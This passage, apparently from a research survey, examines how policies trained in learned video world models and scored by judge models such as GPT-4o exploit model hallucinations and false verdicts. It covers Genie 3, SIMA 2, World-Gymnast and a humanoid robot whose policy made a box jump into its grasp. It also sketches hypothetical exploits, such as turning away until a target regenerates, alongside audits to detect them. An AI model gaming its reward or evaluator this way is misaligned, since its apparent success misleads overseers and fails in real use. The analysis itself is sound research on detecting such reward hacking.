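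The model had been accurate about towers in the games it was trained on, but in games played by the final policy it predicted 1.79 times as many fallen towers as there really were. After the model was trained on new games played by that policy, the ratio fell to 1.16. To measure the effect of this repair, Kieto trained the same starting policy for 40 updates in each version of the model. The policy trained in the old version won 49.0% of real games and the one trained in the repaired version won 58.2%, a difference of 9.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 14.7).

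With the repairs and the penalty combined, the final policy won 421 of 600 real games (70.2%) from one side of the map and none from the other. The game favours the first side so heavily that the opponent, a policy supplied with the game, wins every game from there when it plays itself. The 70.2% therefore shows good transfer to the real game but not superior play. Producing the final policy also took about 46,000 real games, mostly to decide which version to keep, and a robot could not supply that many trials.

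Practice runs in video models may also get longer. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, describes a method called Horizon Imagination that reduces the computation they need by denoising several future frames at once. Longer runs let a policy learn slower strategies, but they also leave more time for errors to build up and for the policy to benefit from exploits.

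### Comparing a score in the copy with a score in the original

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), another survey, treats the score in the original game, not the reward inside the copy, as the measure of success. That score is the right measure of transfer, but to detect exploitation a researcher needs both the score and the reward, preferably from before and after training.

Hafner and colleagues published no success rates inside Dreamer 4's model, so their results don't show whether practice there taught the policy to exploit the model's errors. The imitation policy made an iron pickaxe in about 17% of real episodes, and the figure after practice was 29%. Suppose, using invented figures for the model, that the imitation policy had appeared to succeed in 25% of comparable attempts inside it, 8 points above the real rate. If the figure inside the model had risen to 37% after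 practice, the gap would still be 8 points, and the policy would have gained no more from the errors than before. If it had risen to 70%, the gap would be 41 points, and most of the apparent improvement would be false. The published result would be 29% in both cases. Alonso and colleagues likewise give only real scores for DIAMOND.

A gap also does not show what caused it. In the 2018 experiment, the largest gap arose at a temperature where the monsters failed to fire whatever the player did, so the player needed no trick. A small gap does not rule out exploits either, because a copy can be too hard in one respect and too easy in another, and the two errors can cancel out in the average.

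Replaying actions would be more informative. A researcher could take the copy's highest-scoring rollouts, restore the same starting points in the original game and repeat the actions there. Any success that disappears may have been hallucinated, and the generated video would show how it came about. This would have been feasible for DIAMOND because Atari emulators can save and restore a game exactly, but the DIAMOND paper reports no such test. Kieto built a tool that does the reverse. It feeds actions from real games into the model and shows where the two diverge, which exposes errors on the paths the policy takes in the real game but not on those it takes only in the copy.

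The tool did reveal risky play that the win rate had hidden. In Kieto's repaired model, heroes died less than half as often as in the real game. The policy that won 70.2% of its matches in the real game took risks as if heroes died that rarely there too, and it lost 3.3 heroes for every enemy it killed.

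## Genie 3 and SIMA 2, where no original exists to check against

The comparisons in the previous section require the original game, but Google DeepMind's Genie models generate new worlds from a text prompt or an image, so there is no original to compare against. For example, if an agent reaches a lollipop in a generated candy store by walking through the counter, nobody can repeat the walk in an original store to check whether the counter should have blocked it.

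### From 16 frames to two minutes

In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained the first version on 30,000 hours of internet videos of two-dimensional platform games. The model worked with sequences of 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video at ten frames per second. According to Kowatek's *Google's Genie 2 "world model" reveal leaves more questions than answers*, it generated roughly one frame per second, far too slow to play.

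The videos carried no record of which buttons the players had pressed, so a separate network had to infer the actions. It compared successive frames and summarised each change as one of eight codes. To play, a person picks a code instead of pressing a button. Bruce and colleagues found that each code kept its meaning from one image to another. In principle, though, a code could combine the player's movement with something the player didn't cause. If coins tended to appear when players jumped, the code for jumping might also produce a coin, and an agent rewarded for coins could keep jumping to get more.

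To measure how much the actions mattered, Bruce and colleagues generated video from the action codes inferred for a recorded clip, then from random codes, and compared both with the recording. A large difference in how closely the two match the recording shows that the actions change the picture, but not that they change it correctly, because the recording contains only what followed the player's own actions. Even with a model trained on real games, researchers have an original to check against only for the moves that somebody recorded.

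Genie 2 followed in December 2024 with three-dimensional worlds, and Google DeepMind (2024) proposed it as a limitless source of new places for training and evaluating agents. Willison (2024) compared it with Oasis, the generated Minecraft in which structures built themselves. Whenever an Oasis player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the model lost the player's location and generated a new world. He wrote that Genie 2 at least partly addressed that problem.

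Genie 3 arrived in August 2025. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that it runs at 24 frames per second in 720p, that its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, and that its visual memory goes back up to one minute. At that rate, one minute is 1,440 frames, while GameNGen could consult 64. Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains that Genie 3 has no explicit three-dimensional map to keep a place the same and no game engine running in the background.

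"Several minutes" may be an overestimate. According to TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*, Google told a game developers' conference that the worlds hold together for around a minute, then quickly break down. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also report that the agent can perform only a limited range of actions, and that the model simulates interactions between several independent characters poorly and does not reproduce the geography of real places exactly. They add that written text is often legible only if the world's description supplied it.

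Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, the newest version, on 27 October 2026 as a research preview for a small group of testers. The company's page, *Genie 4*, describes it as its most realistic and interactive world model yet. Scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, compared with one minute for Genie 3, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans*. Le Goff's *Genie 4 ajoute du son et des commandes en direct* reports that DeepMind lists object persistence and drift over long sessions among the remaining limits. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* reports that visual details drift and objects abruptly change or vanish.

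### How SIMA 2 practised in Genie 3

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that plays 3D games as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The team built it on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's general-purpose AI model. The agent learned first from recordings of people playing, then by reinforcement learning in commercial games and research environments, all of which had conventional engines. The team then placed it in Genie 3 worlds and found that it could walk to points of interest without further training.

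The SIMA Team then used what it calls self-improvement, in which the agent learns from its own scored attempts instead of new human demonstrations. In the full set-up, one Gemini model looks at the current scene and proposes a task that the agent can probably achieve. SIMA 2 attempts the task, and a second Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, using a rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success, and the scored attempts become training data for the next version of the agent.

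The team ran this full loop in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never seen. For the Genie 3 experiment, it split a set of worlds and tasks into urban scenes, where the agent practised, and natural ones, where the team tested it. One practice task was to find a lollipop in a candy store, and one test task was to reach a red mushroom. Most tasks required the agent to find its way to something. The paper does not specify whether people or Gemini wrote the tasks.

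| Where the agent was tested | Basis of the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Games and research environments used in training | Game state, on-screen signals or human raters | About twice the success rate of the earlier SIMA 1 |
| ASKA, fixed set of tasks | Gemini | At first above 50 on less than a quarter of tasks, eventually on all |
| ASKA, progress through the game | Items unlocked in the game | Built a shelter within an hour, further than SIMA 2 got before this practice |
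| Genie 3, urban worlds used for practice | Gemini | Higher scores on nearly all tasks, often by 25 points or more |
| Genie 3, natural worlds not used for practice | Gemini | Higher scores on most tasks |

The last two rows are measured in points on Gemini's scale, not percentages of attempts. A 25-point gain can therefore turn a failure into a success, as from 30 to 55, or raise a score that already counted as a success, as from 55 to 80.

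The third row is the most reassuring because ASKA has its own rules. Gemini supplied the rewards during practice, but the agent's progress afterwards depended on what it did in the game, and a mistaken Gemini score cannot add a shelter there. The Genie 3 results have no such independent check, since Genie 3 generated the video for both practice and the test, and Gemini scored both.

### What the natural worlds can rule out

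Neither the SIMA 2 paper nor the Genie 3 announcement reports a test of whether agents exploit Genie 3. The closest is the evaluation in natural worlds, where the agent had not practised. An agent that had memorised its practice scenes, or relied on a glitch found only in generated shops, would probably have gained little there.

But Genie 3 generated all the worlds, so the same error can appear in both a forest and a street. Testing the agent in new scenery removes only the errors specific to the training scenery. Suppose Genie 3 tended to put the object of a search into view whenever the agent spun round. The agent could then find lollipops in the city and mushrooms in the woods by spinning, and its test scores would rise along with its training scores.

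The SIMA Team also used a small set of recordings to calibrate Gemini's rubric so that its scores matched people's preferences between pairs of attempts. This guards against some bad verdicts, though judge models still make errors. It offers less protection against false video, because a person who sees the agent standing in front of a lollipop would also call the task done, unless they noticed how the lollipop got there.

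The improvement probably came mainly from ordinary skill. SIMA 2 began as a competent imitator of human players, the tasks were mostly navigation, and learning to walk up to a visible object should help in any world. But this is an inference from the set-up, and the published scores would look the same if a quarter of the gain came from exploiting flaws in the generated worlds.

The team could have run a better check in three of its research environments, Construction Lab, Playhouse and WorldLab, which give direct access to the positions of objects. Testing SIMA 2 there before and after its practice in Genie 3 would show whether the practice had taught it anything that works in a world with fixed rules. The paper reports the Genie-trained agent's results only in Genie 3. Higher scores in the research environments after the practice would be good evidence of real skill, but unchanged scores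 would be harder to interpret, because practice in photorealistic streets might not help in a simple playroom even if the agent had not exploited the generated worlds.

### A world that does not receive the goal

Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that Genie 3 is "not aware of the agent's goal" and simulates the future from the agent's actions. If SIMA 2 presses the same keys whether it is looking for a lollipop or the exit, its goal should not affect the frames Genie 3 generates.

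This removes the source of hallucinated success that Hafner and colleagues guarded against when they kept task information out of Dreamer 4's world model.

Information about the goal can still leak in through the description Genie 3 generates the world from. Someone who wants a lollipop task will probably ask for a candy store with lollipops, and Genie 3 may generate them too readily. Text may also leak the goal. If the task is to find a bakery and the description of the street includes its name, the bakery's sign may be the only legible one. An agent could learn to walk towards whatever it can read, which would work in Genie 3 but fail in a real street full of legible signs.

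An agent's actions can also reveal its goal to the world model. GameNGen may generate an enemy when a player keeps shooting. Similarly, a model trained on people's videos might generate something worth reaching on a shelf when an agent approaches the shelf carefully.

An agent can also exploit a world model that isn't biased towards its success, as the fireball trick of 2018 showed. Withholding the goal from the world model prevents that bias, but the agent can still search for the model's mistakes, and the judge, which is given the goal, may reward the agent for exploiting them.

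Genie 4 makes the arrangement less clear. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) describes a mode in which another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, monitors the running scene, breaks a task into steps and checks whether each step is complete. Gemini also adapts a user's typed requests to the scene. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports a robotics experiment in which Gemini 4 Argon broke tasks into steps that Genie 4 simulated.

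Such a director is useful for showing a plan, but it could harm training if the plan also guided what the generator produces next. If the plan is "the robot picks up the cup", the video may show the cup rising even when the agent's own movements would have missed it. The accounts of Genie 4 describe rehearsing robot scenarios and mention training agents such as SIMA as a possible later use. That training would require keeping the plan from the generator or limiting the plan to events the agent doesn't control.

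### Which defects an agent could use

TechRadar's article warns that an AI trained on wrong physics may become very good at solving problems that don't exist outside the simulation. An agent would learn to do this only from a defect that it can trigger repeatedly for a higher score. The exploits below follow from known weaknesses of Genie-style models, and none comes from a report about SIMA 2.

Once an object has been out of sight for longer than the model's memory lasts, the model has to generate that part of the scene again. An agent told to get away from a dog could turn its back until the dog no longer existed. An agent searching a shop for an item could keep returning to the same empty shelf, which would gain it nothing in a real shop but may produce new contents in a generated one after each long absence.

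Suppose a redrawn shelf shows a lollipop 20% of the time, independently of what was there before. The chance of seeing at least one lollipop is then 49% in three looks and 89% in ten. If the model has a one-minute memory, the agent has to stay away for a minute between looks, so a three-minute session allows about three. A two-minute memory allows two looks, which lowers the chance to 36%. In a world like Oasis, where a glance at the sky is enough, ten looks might take less than a minute.

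If an honest search of the whole shop succeeds 60% of the time, training would favour the honest search in the first two worlds and sky-gazing in the third. A longer memory therefore offers some protection by making the trick too slow to beat an honest search, but it doesn't remove the defect. The protection weakens as sessions get longer.

If places change while they are out of view, an agent told to go to a red house could turn away and back until a red house appeared nearby. Oasis and some of DIAMOND's models of *Counter-Strike* had a similar defect. The video may look smooth throughout, since the street changes while it is out of frame.

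SIMA 2's rubric gives some accidental protection here because it penalizes unnecessary actions, such as repeated turning in the street. But the same rule could encourage other exploits. Walking straight through a shop counter is more direct than walking around it, so a judge that overlooks the counter would give the route through it a higher score.

An agent learns little from a wall that gives way at random. But the wall might give way only when the agent approaches at a certain angle, or only after a minute, when the picture has begun to break down. Training would then reward the agent for approaching at that angle or for waiting, at least until the unnecessary actions outweighed the gain.

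Another defect may be impossible to see in any single video. When an agent opens a cupboard for the first time, Genie 3 has to generate the contents, and no earlier frame shows what they should be. If the agent is looking for a lollipop and Genie 3 nearly always puts it in the first cupboard the agent opens, every video will look reasonable, but the agent will find the lollipop on its first try far more often than it would in a real shop. An agent trained in such a world would never learn to keep searching when the first cupboard doesn't contain what it is looking for.

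### Testing a world against itself

When a generated world has no original to compare it with, a researcher can still check whether it is consistent with what it generated earlier. Four properties need separate tests because a world can have some without the others.

| Property | What to check | How an agent might use a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Visual continuity | Each frame follows smoothly from the one before | A sudden jump leaves the agent beside its target |
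| Spatial consistency | A street has the same layout when the agent returns | It turns round until the destination is close |
| Object identity | The object on the table is still the same object | It holds any object until it turns into the right one |
| Rule-consistent change | Doors, liquids and falling objects behave the same way each time | It approaches a wall at the one angle that lets it through |

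Smooth video is the easiest of these properties to notice and the least informative. A player can leave a shop, come back two minutes later and find a different shop, even though every frame looked right. An object can also keep its identity while breaking the world's rules, as when an ice cube looks the same after an hour in the sun. Conversely, a dog that is missing when the player returns may have walked away, so a test of permanence should use objects that don't move on their own.

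Parker-Holder and Fruchter support their claim of permanence by showing a generated Greek temple at 0, 20 and 40 seconds. The trees to the left of the building stay the same although they go in and out of view. Forty seconds is within the stated one-minute memory, so the demonstration ends before forgetting should begin. It also covers only one scene and gives no failure rate. Willison's observation about Oasis is an equally informal test with the opposite result, and it concerns a human player. SIMA 2 did train in Genie 3 worlds, but the SIMA Team published no measurement of their permanence.

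Zhu and Cai (2026), in their review of AI agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, list Genie 3 among company previews. They accept such sources as evidence of a system's design and of the company's own tests, but note that they usually lack independent replication and complete counts of attempts. The temple example has no such count. A proper test might hide a fixed object for 10, 30, 60 and 90 seconds, a hundred times each, and report how often it came back unchanged. As a control, the camera should stay on the object for the same periods, to separate memory failures from ordinary drift.

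Even a full count could miss an exploit if it averaged over ordinary behaviour. Suppose objects vanish in 5% of cases when the player looks away, but in 80% when the player looks straight down while walking backwards. If that movement makes up 1% of the test, the overall rate is 5.75%, which looks harmless. An agent rewarded for making things vanish would learn to use that movement more often. The test therefore has to include the trained agent's own behaviour, or an agent trained specifically to find such failures.

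A simpler audit would use the videos that training already produces. People could sample the highest-scoring attempts from before and after practice and count those in which an object appears from nowhere, a place changes or the agent passes through something solid. If such events occur in 10% of successes before practice and 40% after, training has probably reinforced them. A steady 10% would suggest that the agent had not learned to cause them. This audit needs no original, but it would miss problems that break no visible rule, such as the lollipop always being in the first cupboard.

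Checking for errors of that kind requires a comparison with something outside the generated world. Google announced at its I/O developer conference that the world generator would gain real locations from Street View, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*. Photographs of a real street could show whether a generated doorway is in the right place, but not what happens when an agent pushes the door.

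A conventional game could supply both. Genie 3 accepts an opening image as well as a text description, so a researcher could start it from a screenshot of a game and send the same key presses to both worlds. If something visible in the screenshot behaved differently in the two videos, such as a fence that stopped the player in only one of them, the researcher could treat the game's version as correct. The comparison would start to fail once the player turned the first corner, because the screenshot does not show what is there. Genie 3 would have to invent it, so a difference from the game would no longer count as an error.

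## UniSim and World-Gymnast, where robots practise in video and a model keeps score

Unlike Genie's worlds, the generated videos in robot projects imitate a real setting that researchers can test against. After a policy has practised in generated video, they can run it on a real arm with real objects and count its successes. Those trials are slow, though, and an early project published examples of real successes but no success rate.

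### UniSim's mixed footage

Yang, Du and colleagues (2023) described UniSim, a video model of everyday scenes, in *Learning Interactive Real-World Simulators*. They trained it on a mix of sources because no single kind covered everything they wanted. Internet photos show many objects but little movement, videos of people cooking contain no motor commands, and robot recordings contain commands but are scarce. They also included scans of buildings and footage from conventional simulators. UniSim took actions as input, either as text, such as "open the drawer", or as small movements of a robot arm.

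In one UniSim experiment, a policy for a robot that pushes coloured blocks around a table first learned to copy demonstrations, then practised in UniSim's generated video. A second network supplied the reward by estimating from the current image how close the task was to completion. Over 48 tasks, success rose from 58% to 81%. On tasks that only required pointing at a block, it rose from 12% to 71%.

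Both results come from UniSim's own video, which the researchers inspected for successes. They then ran the policy on the real robot without further training and showed it completing tasks such as moving a blue cube to a green circle, but gave no success rate. In another simulated test, a second policy, trained to plan longer rearrangements, closed 34% of the distance to the goal positions, compared with 7% for one trained on the original short recordings.

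Yang and colleagues reported that UniSim hallucinated. When they gave a tabletop robot the instruction "wash hands", the table in the video turned into a sink, or the view moved away and a sink appeared. An apple in a drawer could also vanish, because the model used only a few recent frames.

The sink example suggests a risk with text actions, which often state the result they are meant to produce. A policy that acted by writing sentences might complete a task in the video just by describing it as done. The block-pushing policy could not do this because it output movements.

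### How World-Gymnast trains a policy

World-Gymnast, released in February 2026, is the system in which a robot arm practised putting a carrot on a plate. Sharma and colleagues started from OpenVLA, a public vision-language-action policy with 7 billion parameters, and trained it to imitate recordings of a WidowX tabletop arm. The policy then practised 17 tasks, such as stacking cups and lifting a battery, in a video world model with about 600 million parameters. The world model's context window covers 20 frames, so the starting image drops out halfway through a 40-step rollout.

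GPT-4o judges each attempt from only every third frame. Its prompt includes a warning that a video model generated the frames and that they may contain artifacts, which could stop it from failing a good attempt because of a smudge. But the prompt has no instruction to reject physically impossible successes, so a carrot that jumps onto the plate satisfies the task. Skipping frames makes such a jump harder to notice, because ordinary movements also look abrupt when two out of three frames are missing.

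### GRPO and the weight of a rare success

The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which WoVR also uses. It scores each rollout against the others in its group, as in the earlier calculation with two successes out of eight. The size of the advantage depends heavily on how rare success is within the group.

| Successes in a group of eight | Average reward | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
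|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.75 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.35 | −2.47 |

This helps a policy learn from a lucky first success, but it also magnifies false ones. Suppose all eight rollouts fail and the judge wrongly accepts one. With correct verdicts, the algorithm would have discarded the group. Instead, it gives the failed attempt an advantage of 2.47 and raises the probability of every movement in it. If five rollouts had succeeded and the judge had wrongly accepted a sixth, the false success would have had an advantage of only 0.54. So a false reward does the most damage on tasks the policy can hardly do yet.

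GRPO limits how much each update can change the policy. Once a rewarded movement is 1.28 times as probable as it was at the start of the round, the formula gives no further incentive to raise its probability. For movements in failed rollouts, the incentive to lower the probability ends at 0.8 times the starting value. But the limits reset after each round. If every round raised a movement's probability by 28%, a movement that began at 1% would pass 50% after 16 rounds.

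GRPO usually has another restraint, a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, like the one in Dreamer 4's training. Sharma and colleagues dropped this penalty, following an earlier project on robot policies. They report that this and three other changes together stabilised training and improved exploration.

Without the penalty, a policy can move further from the footage the world model learned from. Kieto's policy collapsed without one, but World-Gymnast's did not, at least on the tasks Sharma and colleagues tested. They report no run with the penalty, so their results don't show whether it would have helped or hurt.

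### Results on the real arm

Sharma and colleagues tested their policies on AutoEval, a public platform that automatically runs trials on real WidowX arms. Each result below comes from 50 trials, run in five batches of ten, and is reported with the standard error across batches.

| Task | Imitation only | Imitation plus selected generated rollouts | Training in a hand-built simulator | World-Gymnast |
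|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 ± 10% | 30 ± 10% | 34 ± 7% | 58 ± 4% |
| Close the drawer | 62 ± 6% | 60 ± 8% | 74 ± 5% | 62 ± 6% |
| Put the eggplant into the blue sink | 4 ± 4% | 10 ± 3% | 32 ± 10% | 72 ± 10% |
| Put the eggplant into the yellow basket | 8 ± 4% | 17 ± 17% | 40 ± 10% | 78 ± 2% |

The eggplant results are strong. In the blue-sink task, the policy went from 2 successes in 50 trials to 36, which is the basis for the paper's claim of an 18-fold improvement. The 18-point gain on opening the drawer is less certain, at about 1.7 standard errors, and the policy did not improve at closing the drawer. The error ranges cover only variation between batches of trials, so they don't account for the chance that a second training run might have produced a better or worse policy.

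None of the four tasks was in World-Gymnast's training set, but five of the 17 practice tasks involved an eggplant and none involved a drawer. The policy improved most on the objects it had practised with. This suggests it learned something about grasping and placing eggplants, rather than just a trick that worked in one generated scene.

The policy trained in SIMPLER, the hand-built simulator, did better at closing the drawer, although its 12-point lead is only about 1.5 standard errors. It did worse on the other three tasks, even though it had practised in digital copies of all four test scenes. However, the two policies were trained with different rewards as well as in different worlds. The starting policy rarely succeeded in SIMPLER, so Sharma and colleagues added partial rewards at each step, including 0.1 for grasping an object and 0.1 for lifting it. A policy could in principle collect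 these by holding an eggplant in the air without putting it down. Sharma and colleagues don't report whether this happened, so some of SIMPLER's disadvantage may come from its reward function.

For the second column, Sharma and colleagues ran the imitation policy in the world model, kept the rollouts that a judge accepted, and trained the policy to imitate those too. This improved results little on the eggplant tasks and not at all on the drawers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the method is more vulnerable to hallucinations and wrong verdicts. That is plausible, because if a policy succeeds in roughly 4 attempts out of 100 and a quarter of the failures pass as successes, the selected set contains 4 real successes and 24 false ones. But World-Gymnast's own training is exposed to the same false successes, and no experiment isolated why it did better.

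### A false video or a false verdict

World-Gymnast is vulnerable to both model exploitation and reward hacking. The video may show an eggplant landing in the basket when a real one would have dropped on the table, or it may correctly show the eggplant beside the basket and the judge model may still score the attempt as a success.

Suppose 10% of failing attempts look successful in the video. The judge accepts 95% of the attempts that look successful and 10% of those that look like failures. The chance that a failing attempt earns a reward is then

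0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 18.5%.

A perfect judge would bring this down only to 10%, and so would a perfect world model with the original judge.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, tested GPT-4o's verdicts on videos with known outcomes, some from a conventional simulator and some from a real robot. They report that it was usually right and very rarely called a failure a success. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, later tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 48 real AutoEval episodes that people had already labelled. It recognised all 24 successes but also called 6 of the 24 failures successes.

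With only 24 failures, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 47%. The newer judge also received only three frames per episode, compared with about 14 for World-Gymnast's judge, so its errors may reflect missing frames more than poor judgment. But all six errors scored a failure as a success, which would add false rewards in training. If the errors were independent, a group of eight failed rollouts would contain at least one false success 90% of the time at a 25% error rate, and still 34% of the time at a 5% error rate.

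Random wrong verdicts, like random glitches in the video, mostly add noise. A policy can exploit wrong verdicts only if they depend on something it controls. For instance, the judge might tend to pass attempts in which the eggplant hovers above the basket in the last frame or the gripper hides it from the camera. Training would then reward the policy for hovering or blocking the view.

Running the judge several times on the same video helps only with random errors. When Sharma and colleagues tested policies inside the world model, they took a majority vote of five verdicts per rollout. If each verdict has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the vote is wrong about 6% of the time, but if the judge misreads the picture the same way every time, voting doesn't help. Scardecchia and Yang's judge made its six errors even with a majority vote of three. Repeated votes also can't reveal that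 the video itself is false, although HaWMPO, a later method, checks a verdict across several generated videos.

Both checks of the judges used real or simulator footage, so they did not measure how often a judge accepts a success that a video model has hallucinated. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* (2026) proposes a judge with a detailed rubric to keep the world model's errors from affecting the verdict. A rubric could help the judge reject an eggplant that appears from nowhere, but not a plausible grasp that would have failed in reality.

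### WorldGym's optimism about unfamiliar movements

The world model in World-Gymnast comes from WorldGym, a system for testing robot policies in generated video. Quevedo and colleagues described its first version before the published paper, *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). In the first version, they compared success rates in the world model with those in LIBERO, the conventional simulator it imitated. They tested the OpenVLA policy unchanged, then with random noise added to its movements.

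| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, average of four groups of tasks | 67% | 42% |
| With noise of 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
| With noise of 0.2 | 6% | 28% |
| With noise of 0.5 | 0% | 12% |

The world model underrated the ordinary policy, whose movements were in its training footage, and overrated the noisy policies. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the model is more likely to hallucinate success when the movements are unfamiliar. They also show an orange disappearing and one object changing into another, and suggest that the training footage contains too few frames of objects being handled.

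They stress that the model ranked the three noisy policies correctly, but it did not do so when the ordinary policy is included. Slight noise cut success in LIBERO from 67% to 9%, yet the noisy policy scored 8 points higher than the ordinary one in the world model. The error ranges of about 15 points are too wide to show that the order really reversed, but the 58-point drop did not appear in the world model. Training that compared these two policies inside the model would have had no basis for favouring the one that worked. Some of the false successes may have come from the judge, but its low error rate on LIBERO videos makes the world model the more likely source.

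Errors in this direction favour exploitation, because reinforcement learning keeps trying movements that were not in the footage. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* (2026) describes the same fault in other video models, which "self-correct" failures into false successes. The paper adds that current designs capture the effects of actions poorly even when their training footage contains many failures.

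Other evidence about WorldGym is more favourable. *WorldGym*, the abstract of a 2025 talk by Yang, reports that success rates in the model correlate highly with those of real robots. Scardecchia and Yang later ran the same 17-task test with five world models of their own and three robot policies. With ten denoising steps per frame, the setting World-Gymnast uses, the correlations with real success ranged from 0.49 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect.

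Generating video with two steps takes less computation, but it lowered the correlation for a conventionally trained model from 0.51 to 0.21. That model also ranked a policy called Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on real robots. Two models whose compressed frames were designed to be easier to predict kept the right order. Saving computation this way can therefore change which policy appears better, and training depends on that comparison.

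The rubric-based system has a much higher reported correlation, 0.989, with a ranking of eight policies on real robots. But those policies had not trained in the world model that scored them. A model can rank policies trained elsewhere well and still overrate one that has learned, over thousands of rollouts, what it rewards.

### Updating the model and training on the test scene

Sharma and colleagues also let the policy practise on the test scenes by giving the world model, WorldGym, one starting image and the instruction for each AutoEval scene, then running more reinforcement learning from there. Success at closing the real drawer rose from 62% to 100% without any practice in the real world. This happened even though WorldGym had not been trained on AutoEval images and might have hallucinated in ways that misled the policy. Performance on other tasks generally got worse, which Sharma and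 colleagues attribute to overfitting.

In another experiment they corrected the world model, much as Ha and Schmidhuber had proposed, by training it further on recordings of about 100 real attempts at each of the four tasks. Its video of a drawer being opened then followed the real footage more closely, and a policy trained in the updated model closed the drawer 95% of the time.

That is a large gain over 62%, but the update may not have caused it. A policy that practised in the original model, starting from the test scenes, had already reached 100% on the same task. A fair test would give two policies the same amount of practice from the same images, one in the old model and one in the new. The paper gives no post-update figures for opening the drawer or for the eggplants, where false grasps are a more obvious danger.

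### How much exploitation could the results hide?

World-Gymnast's policy averaged a 67.5% success rate over the four real tasks, compared with 28.5% for imitation alone. It placed a real eggplant in a real basket in 39 of 50 attempts. A policy that had mainly learned to trigger false successes would not do that, so exploitation cannot have dominated its training. Some exploitation may still have occurred, because some of the 11 failures may have come from a grasp that worked only in the video rather than from ordinary clumsiness.

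Success rates inside the world model cannot settle this, because Sharma and colleagues measured them on different tasks. The policy's success rate there rose from 58% to 74%. Versions that practised with extra objects in the scene, new instructions or more tasks reached 78% to 81%, but the paper reports no trials of them on real robots. The extra 4 to 7 points could come from skill or from errors in the video or the verdicts.

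Sharma and colleagues could test this more directly with the attempts they recorded to update the world model. They saved the images and movements, so they could replay the failed attempts in the original model and count how many turned into successes. They show one such replay, of a drawer-opening sequence, and compare it by eye. Comparing the counts for failures from before and after practice would show whether training had made the policy more likely to fail in ways that the world model shows as success.

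## A humanoid robot that exploited its world model, and the repairs that followed

Nobody replayed World-Gymnast's failures, so we don't know whether its policy exploited any errors. Amigo and colleagues, who also trained the cube-pushing robot, show video of two rollouts in which a humanoid robot's policy exploits the world model by getting hold of a box without grasping it. The first version of their paper, in February 2026, covered only a tabletop arm and the four-legged robot. They added the humanoid and its exploits in a revision that was online by late May.

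### A policy with nothing to imitate

The humanoid, a Unitree G1, has to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. The policy controls the right arm and hips and issues ten commands per second, which a separate NVIDIA controller turns into whole-body movements. The world model has about 1.4 billion parameters and follows the design of Dreamer 4. At first it learned from 16.5 hours of play data.

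Unlike the policies of World-Gymnast and Dreamer 4, which started from imitation, the humanoid's policy started with random movements, and nothing kept it close to recorded behaviour. Demonstrations did shape the reward, however. While recording, operators pressed a button to mark when they were performing the task, and a classifier learned to recognise frames from those stretches. A frame with the box in the robot's hand resembles those frames, regardless of how the box got there.

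The training algorithm, DMO, estimates how a small change to each movement would alter the reward that follows and adjusts the policy accordingly, whereas GRPO compares whole rollouts. Making these estimates through the large world model would take 128 NVIDIA H100 chips, so a smaller recurrent model makes them while the large model generates the frames. The policy practiced the box task for 4 million frames, or about 111 hours at ten frames per second.

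The smaller model is the one that made a cube appear from nowhere when the real cube was hidden. In DMO it needs to be accurate only one step ahead, because the large model supplies a new frame at each step. Policies that Amigo and colleagues trained in the smaller model alone failed all ten real trials on each of three tasks. This shows how much the better video matters, but not whether the policies exploited the smaller model or simply learned from its bad predictions.

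### The jumping box and the invisible pull

In the first exploit, the hand moves into a lifting pose and the box jumps into its grasp. In the second, the hand stays at a distance and the box moves towards it, drawn by what Amigo and colleagues call an "invisible force".

The play data is a likely cause. When an operator's robot held its hand in a lifting pose, the box was probably in the hand most of the time. A network trained on this footage could learn that the pose and the box go together without learning that the fingers have to close on the handle first. The invisible pull could come from a similar association between a hand drawing back and a box following it. Nobody has tested either explanation.

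Two rollouts from one robot show that the problem Ha and Schmidhuber met in a small learned Doom can also occur in a large, modern video model. They are too few to support the claim on Amigo and colleagues' project page that a policy trained to a high reward "inevitably finds physical hallucinations". The paper doesn't report how often the box jumped or how many training runs produced the exploit.

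### Repair by running the exploit

To repair the world model, Amigo and colleagues first train a policy until it exploits the model. They then run that policy on the real robot, record what happens and fine-tune the world model on the recordings. On the real robot, the hand takes its pose and the box stays on the table, so the new footage shows the case that the model got wrong. They then train a new policy in the repaired model and repeat the cycle. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of recordings to the original 16.5, or about 38 minutes per round.

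Control engineers worked in a similar way long before video models. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explained why a single batch of data is often not enough. Suppose a pose makes up 0.1% of the footage. A model can be wrong about that pose every time and still be right about the other 99.9%. But if a policy spends half its time in that pose, the model will be wrong half the time, which is 500 times its error rate on the footage.

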